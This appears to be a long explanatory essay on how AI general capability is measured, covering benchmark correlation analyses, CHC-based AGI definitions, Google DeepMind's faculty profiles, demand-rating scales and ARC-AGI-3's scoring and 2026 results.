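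Forecasts are less reliable. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because models trained to reason at length came out just afterwards.

A single number also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index score down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led the index at the time with 166, scoring 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering despite a lower overall score. The overall score also doesn't reflect the gap Hong found between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work.

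### Why scores rise together

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate without reflecting one general ability, because newer language models are better at almost everything. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly among children aged four to twelve because older children do better at both, even if vocabulary had nothing to do with running. Epoch AI notes that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks whose results span many years.

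To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated how each benchmark's scores rose with release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment using factor analysis, and the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of that drop is very uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero. Improvement over time therefore seems to explain part of the general factor but not all of it. The adjustment may remove too much, because newer models often are more generally capable.

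Shared training could explain much of the remaining correlation. Most developers train similar kinds of models on overlapping collections of internet text. A developer with more data, computing power or expertise can improve its model at law, coding and arithmetic at once. The scores would then correlate even if the model used different methods for each subject.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

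The title refers to a weak second component in Epoch's data. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. This is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because the component was only borderline significant.

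The first component accounted for about half the variance in Epoch's analysis, compared with 90% in Krakauer's. Epoch used many more benchmarks, including tests of video, computer use and games, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The strength of a general factor depends heavily on which tests are included.

Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at. A company that trains its model for ten famous tests will raise all ten scores together, which strengthens the general factor without necessarily improving anything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate such models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. It suggests checking whether the index predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on. However, outsiders rarely know what the training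 data contained, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

### A summary or a cause

Psychologists distinguish between *g* as a statistic and *g* as a cause. The statistic summarises the correlations among scores on a set of tests. The causal claim is that people have a single capacity, such as mental speed, that makes them better or worse at all the tests. Nearly everyone accepts the statistic, but researchers still dispute the causal claim.

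Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate without any single capacity behind them, because each test might draw on many small abilities that other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 independent and equally important abilities, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. That is about the average correlation between tests given to people, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but nothing in the example corresponds to general intelligence.

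Similar overlaps probably exist in language models. Almost every benchmark requires a model to read English, keep track of a long text and produce an answer in the right form. A model that improved at any of these would score higher on many benchmarks.

Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by removing the general component from the five-benchmark scores and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The negative average is poor evidence for this because the general component is nearly a plain average of the scores. Removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. If the remainders have equal variances, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.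 The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), which suggests that a general factor did not fully explain the scores even on five tests.

Correlations between scores also don't show how capable any model is. If every model scored 30 points lower on every test, the correlations would stay the same, so a group of very weak models could have as strong a general factor as a group of excellent ones. Ilić and Gignac accept this and treat generality as a pattern that can appear at any level of ability. A general factor therefore can't show whether a model has general intelligence in the sense most people mean, which is closer to a human level of competence. Definitions based on lists of abilities try to specify that level.

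### What fully specified tests leave out

The first component is a weighted sum of the scores in the table, so it can only reflect abilities that affect those scores. Two models might both produce a perfect sales report when the request gives the quarter and the team, but when these details are missing, one asks for them and the other picks a quarter at random. If the benchmarks contain only complete requests, both models get the same scores and therefore the same value on the first component. Adding complete requests in fifty new subjects would not separate them.

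Adding a different kind of benchmark can reveal something the existing ones missed. Krakauer added models to the analysis one by one and measured the angle by which the weights in the first component shifted. With four benchmarks, no model shifted the weights by more than 0.57 degrees. With the graduate science benchmark included, adding DeepSeek V3 shifted them by 6.4 degrees. This model's strengths were distributed differently, which was almost undetectable from the four older benchmarks.

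A general factor might still predict how well models handle underspecified tasks. Models that read better may be more likely to notice a missing detail, and developers who improve execution may also train their models to ask questions. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models on both kinds of task and measure how closely the scores correlate. There is evidence that a model can be good at one kind and poor at the other, and a strong correlation among execution tests cannot rule this out.

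### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. It argues that intelligence tests usually combine three assumptions: that a system should handle many kinds of tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. The paper argues that evaluators need only the first assumption, and that they should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs while leaving open whether any single property explains its performance.

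One basic definition of generality is a model's average success on the tasks it will face. If *f*(*t*) is the model's success on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is a distribution representing those tasks, then generality is the expected value of *f*(*t*) for tasks drawn from *Q*. Suppose 70% of a manager's requests are complete and 30% have details missing. A model that succeeds on 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second has a generality of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The same model would score 90% on a benchmark made up only of complete requests.

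Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on some trivial ones. They therefore also look at how success changes with difficulty, and propose a second measure, 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. A model that solves nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it has a smaller spread than one with the same total success scattered over easy and hard tasks. The measure makes sense only alongside the average, because a model that solves just the easiest tasks also has a small spread and would count as more general than one that solves almost everything.

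Dhar and colleagues also point out that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often used as an intelligence test, follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a reason to doubt that puzzle scores predict everyday usefulness. It is weaker evidence against a general factor based on many benchmarks, because Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks.

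The best argument for keeping the idea of a general ability is that evaluators need to predict how models will perform on untested tasks. An average over known tasks supports such a prediction only if success on them is related to success on new ones, and a general ability would explain that relationship. Zhu tested this kind of prediction by removing each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the models' average on the other 11. The average alone explained 77% of the variation, and replacing it with scores on three factors raised this only to 81%. But the other three work benchmarks were among those 11, which made prediction easier.

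Dhar and colleagues anticipate the objection that intelligence is real. They reply that tasks with overlapping demands can produce the same correlations, and that adding intelligence to the explanation does not improve the measurement. They appear to be right about prediction. An insurer can use a driver's age to predict accidents without deciding why age matters, and Epoch's index would predict time horizons equally well whatever it was called.

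The cause matters more when the new tasks are unlike the old ones. If one ability governs everything a model does, a high index score is also good evidence of how well it handles underspecified requests. If developers have improved many separate skills, the score may be no evidence of a skill they neglected. Replacing "intelligence" with "generality" does not remove this uncertainty, because someone still has to decide which tasks belong in *Q*. If the sample contains no underspecified requests, neither approach tests how well a model handles them.

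## Testing cognitive abilities one by one

Psychologists assess a person's intelligence by starting from a theory of which abilities make it up and testing each one separately, rather than by sampling jobs or averaging whatever exams the person has taken. Several groups of researchers now apply this approach to AI. Someone still has to decide which abilities to include, but having a list makes it easier to check whether it includes the ability to notice an incomplete request.

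### Ten domains with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by applying factor analysis to many kinds of mental tests. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom.

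Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each one 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 for induction and 1 for adaptation.

| Domain | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
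|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar logic problems, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
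| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so their totals are no guide to current models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two scores. For GPT-6 Astra, the nearest substitute for a score is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the model's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence. The model had no results for some of the proposed dimensions. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps and thought only long-term memory would need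 a breakthrough. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

The definition specifies what a model must be able to do but has no fixed set of questions, so evaluators use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two careful evaluators could arrive at different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed long before anyone wanted to judge AI, from the tests and weights, which AI researchers chose and need to disclose.

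Those choices can make the same domain name refer to different abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test for adults. Models scored at or above the 98th percentile on working memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for it. The difference probably comes from the tests' content. Eight of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten points involve sound, images or several media at once, and GPT-5 earned both points for text. On the Wechsler test, the weakness with images appeared under perceptual reasoning, where models scored below the 1st percentile.

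### How one very weak domain affects the total

GPT-5's total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so its perfect mathematics score makes up for its complete lack of long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the total should fall sharply if one is missing. Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of generalised means. For ten domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the formula is:

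M_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. The table shows these means for GPT-5's published scores and for two invented profiles.

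| Profile | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% in every domain | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60% | 57% | 54% | 49% |

Giving GPT-5 a modest long-term memory raises its arithmetic mean by three points but its geometric mean by 54. Fourati's final measure avoids choosing a single value of *p* by averaging M_p over all values from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, the latter based on an earlier total of 58%.

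The stricter means are very sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. With that change, GPT-5's published scores have a geometric mean of about 15%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0%, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the geometric mean would be about 39%.

Fourati also assumes that all ten domains are essential. A deaf adult might score close to zero for auditory processing, and a mean that heavily penalizes low scores would then rate that person's general intelligence close to zero, which is wrong. Lacking long-term memory is a much better example of a weakness that limits everything else.

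As outside support for the 24% figure, Fourati points out that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence because a percentage score depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% overall with no long-term memory and still be badly impaired. They recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total. For most purposes this is better than any of the averages, since a company choosing a model to transcribe meetings needs to know how well it processes audio, which doesn't matter for writing sales reports.

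### Google DeepMind's profile against a human sample

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives no total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. *Metacognition* is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which both draw on several of the basic faculties.

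The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the AI system on tasks that each target a particular faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and should stay private so that no developer can train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school.
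3. For each faculty, calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms, and report the ten percentages as a profile.

Percentiles show how a system compares with people, which points out of ten do not. But Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, and most people would fail that standard. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for human tests, and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten faculties. The profile is useful for finding weaknesses, but a system could fail this standard and still be as general as an ordinary adult.

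The published profiles all describe hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks are public, so a high score may partly reflect training on the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine as a workaround that hides poor memory, but Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that if the system can look up the answers, a history test measures its ability to search. Testing the model and its tools together gives a better picture of what a user will get, but makes it harder to tell why something fails than testing the model separately.

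Burnell and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from *propensities*, which are what a system tends to do. Two systems may be equally able to calculate the risk of a plan, but one may still take more risks. The researchers limit their ten faculties to capabilities and leave measuring propensities to other work.

### Rating the demands of each question

Both frameworks depend on tests that isolate one ability, and such tests are hard to design. A mathematics problem also requires reading, for instance, and a long one requires attention. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that questions mix abilities and measure the mixture in each question.

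Each of the 18 rubrics describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. GPT-4o applied all 18 rubrics to each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.83 among the people before they conferred.

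Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's logical reasoning, they plotted its success rate against the level of logical reasoning required. At each level they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that a failure was less likely to come from another demand. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Adding other models to the study doesn't change this number, but it can change a general factor.

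Measuring questions and models on the same scales helps to explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where the required levels are around 4 and sometimes 5. People could draw opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason mathematically, depending on which result they cite.

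Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check what benchmarks measure. They required a benchmark to have a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to test (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and low demands on everything else (averages below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning, but only its demands for knowledge of the applied and social sciences varied enough to meet the first condition.

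They trained a separate statistical model for each language model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly. The statistical model received only the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They then measured how often a question the language model got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. The weighted average over the 15 language models was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

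Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which measures how well the estimates rank questions, not the share of correct predictions. The score of 0.75 on new benchmarks is a better guide to how the method would perform on unfamiliar work. That is good enough to help decide which model should receive a question, but not to decide which answers can go unchecked.

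The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are also well behind current ones. Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions above level 5 and expected to need higher levels as models improved.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities from patterns in people's test scores. People have similar brains, and a person who can repeat a long list of digits can usually hold other things in mind too. A language model has the whole list in its input and may succeed for a reason that has little to do with human memory. So the same test could measure different things in people and models.

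Raven's matrices are an IQ test in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text rather than images. With text, they beat most people. Most people see the shapes without difficulty, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning, but a model's score on the images may mainly reflect how well it sees. Listing a low score on the images under "reasoning" in a model's profile would therefore be misleading.

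Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to AI and that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as reading text directly without seeing or hearing it. They reply that the faculties describe what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. People also want AI to do work that people now do, so the abilities this work requires are relevant even if a machine does it differently.

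Zhou and colleagues rely less on the human theory. They argue that the population of AI systems is too arbitrary and changes too quickly to supply a stable set of categories, so they combined ideas from human psychology, animal cognition and AI research. They accept that every such scheme reflects the culture of the people who made it. The best evidence for their categories is that they predicted results on new benchmarks, which would be unlikely if they had nothing to do with how models succeed and fail. Their scales also predicted results better than two simpler schemes, one of which classified questions by type of task.

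This defence supports the scales Zhou and colleagues tested, but not necessarily the other two lists. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Even a list that predicts results on ordinary benchmark questions may leave out an ability that those questions never require.

### Where noticing a gap and asking would belong

In the sales example, the manager asks for a report without naming the quarter. In Burnell and colleagues' terms, a good assistant needs metacognition to notice the gap, social cognition to realise that the manager can fill it, and a propensity to ask.

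Metacognition includes judging how likely one's answer is to be right. If two quarters are equally plausible, a model that picks one should give its report no more than a 50% chance of being what the manager wanted. Metacognition also includes remembering where information came from. A model that writes about the third quarter should be able to tell that it, not the manager, specified the quarter.

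Existing tests of metacognition mostly concern facts about the world. Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which they test with questions such as one about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. Khoja and Hiscott describe SimpleQA, a benchmark used for this, as partly a test of whether a model recognises its own uncertainty. GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA's questions. AA-Omniscience, part of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. If the reward and the penalty are equal, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 50% sure.

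These tests come close to measuring whether a model notices missing information, but they cover gaps in the model's knowledge, not gaps in the request. A model could know exactly which historical facts it is unsure of and still overlook that the manager never said which quarter the report should cover. The tests also end when the model declines to answer, whereas a good assistant would ask which quarter and then write the report.

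Hendrycks and colleagues give a social example in which a shopper picks up a can of crisps without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. The model has to say whether she is likely to be aware of the mould. The question contains everything needed to infer her belief, whereas the sales request may contain nothing that reveals which quarter the manager means. The same limit applies to Zhou and colleagues' finding that reasoning models scored higher on questions requiring them to model other minds, which Microsoft describes as progress in interpreting what users intend. Those questions had answers that could be marked right or wrong, so the gains show better inference from the information given but don't show whether the models would ask for information they lack.

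Whether a model asks for missing information also depends on its propensities. A model might identify the missing quarter if someone asked it to check the request for gaps, but still write the report without mentioning it when simply given the job. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring propensities alongside abilities, and Zhou and colleagues suggest extending their scales to include them. However, a new rubric would not be enough for underspecified requests, because the existing ratings describe what a model needs to produce a correct answer, and the correct response to the manager may be a question.

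So none of the three schemes tests whether a model both notices a gap and asks about it. The closest items in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme are theory of mind, avoiding invented facts and adaptation. Together they are worth 7 points, so a model could fail all three and still score 93%. Adaptation is the only one in which the evaluator deliberately withholds part of the task, a card-sorting rule that the model must infer from feedback on its choices. It is worth 1 point, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned.

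## Tests that do not state the goal

In the card-sorting test, the model is told to sort cards but not which rule to use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of computer games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. The design comes from an older argument about why test scores are poor evidence of intelligence.

### Skill and how a system acquires it

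In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a score shows how skilled a system is at a task, but not how it became skilled. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge of the task. If two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million, a tournament would rank them as equals, although the first learned far more from each game. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so by his definition the first program is more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge.

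A test of intelligence in this sense needs tasks that are new to the test-taker and require only knowledge that everyone has. In Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

Developers can still prepare a model less directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the new benchmark, describes how a model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, it may have practised nearly every type of puzzle in the test. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run these tests, believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended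 it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers with no mention of the test, referred to the numbers by the colours the test assigns to them. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles in training, though this doesn't show how much they helped.

### The games and their scoring

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing video games. Each game's first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are deliberately different and harder.

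ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". This is slightly too strong, because the prompt includes the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." However, the prompt does not define winning.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

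The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. For each level, the formula is:

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Here *a* is the number of moves the model made and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. If the median is 20, a model that also makes 20 moves scores 100%. With 40 moves it scores (20/40)², or 25%, and with 100 moves it scores 4%. Squaring the ratio penalises models that find the answer by trying everything. The limit of 1.15 restricts the extra credit for using fewer moves than the median, for example by finding a bug in the game.

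Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If a model scores 100% on the first level, 25% on the second and 36% on the third, then fails the fourth, its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 36%)/15, or about 17%. The overall score is the average over all the games.

The formula counts only moves, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points. It also doesn't account for training, so a system that had practised on thousands of similar games could get the same score as one that had never seen any, although the two would rate very differently under Chollet's definition. The benchmark therefore depends on the private games being new to every model.

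### Scores in 2026

The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March. By the end of November, five models had scored above 97%. However, these scores come from different agent software, and the rise is smaller in a like-for-like comparison.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two versions of the software. The standard version carries forward only the notes that the model itself saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning (the working text it produces before each reply) and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

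| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | — | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

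ARC Prize's *Results* lists the three November scores above 97% but does not name the software used to get them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra used the adapter and gives much lower standard scores for that model and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon therefore presumably also used the adapter for their scores of 97.72% and 99.09%.

GPT-6 Astra's scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester allows. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort, 99.9% at "high" (the third-highest setting) and 96.7% at "none". Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard software, so the comparable figure for Astra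 is 62.7%.

The standard software makes the games harder for reasons that have little to do with discovering goals. OpenAI found that the software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a single set-up for all models makes comparisons fair. That is a good reason to measure progress over the year with the standard column, where the best score rose from 0.50% to 81.2%. The adapter scores are more useful for judging whether a model can work out an unknown goal, because the adapter allows the model to remember what it has worked out so far.

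The results also suggest that finding a goal is different from solving a puzzle whose form is known. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver sees examples and knows what it has to produce, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 at high effort scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. The two models were less than seven points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 28 apart on ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3's scoring may exaggerate the difference between a model that barely progresses and one that solves some games.

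### How models lost and won

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out what the move was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint. It never realised that it should turn and dip the container to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as a version of Breakout. Mistakes like this led models to waste moves on rules that didn't apply.

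Even winning a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 moves under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept acting on the same assumption and never recovered.

ARC Prize concludes that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 thought of the right one but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but then kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. OpenAI's later findings suggest that the software may have contributed to this, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to reconsider questions it has already settled.

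GPT-6 Astra was much better at turning observations into rules. It developed a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. One entry was a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. In a separate test, ARC Prize let the model write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This kind of check could have exposed Opus 4.7's false theory about clicking.

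With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually solved a game. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas paying a person to attempt a game cost about $13 before bonuses.

### General ability or practice at puzzles

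These results could mean that models have become generally better at discovering goals, or developers may have trained them on similar games. Such training would be easy because a program can check whether the player has won. The 25 public games show the format, and ARC Prize released three of them as early as July 2025. Its official scores are meant for models without special preparation, but it cannot inspect the training data of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

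The best evidence against simple memorisation is that models succeeded on private games whose mechanics differed from those of the public ones. Software tailored to particular games may not transfer to others. Before the launch, researchers developed agent software using three public games, then tried it on the others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

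Later software relied on a more general method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Claude Opus 4.8 played the public games, and Fable 5 replayed those on which it did badly. Counting the better score for each game, they reached about 99%. Frieder (2026) had a compressed open model try short sequences of moves and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). It scored 75.56% on the ARC Prize competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in keeping track of hypotheses and testing them. People supplied that method in both systems, whereas Astra appears to have used something like it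 without being told to. It could have learned the method from a wide range of work or from thousands of practice games.

A second set of games can help separate these explanations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The model scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, although on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Fable-class models, which scored around 20%. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

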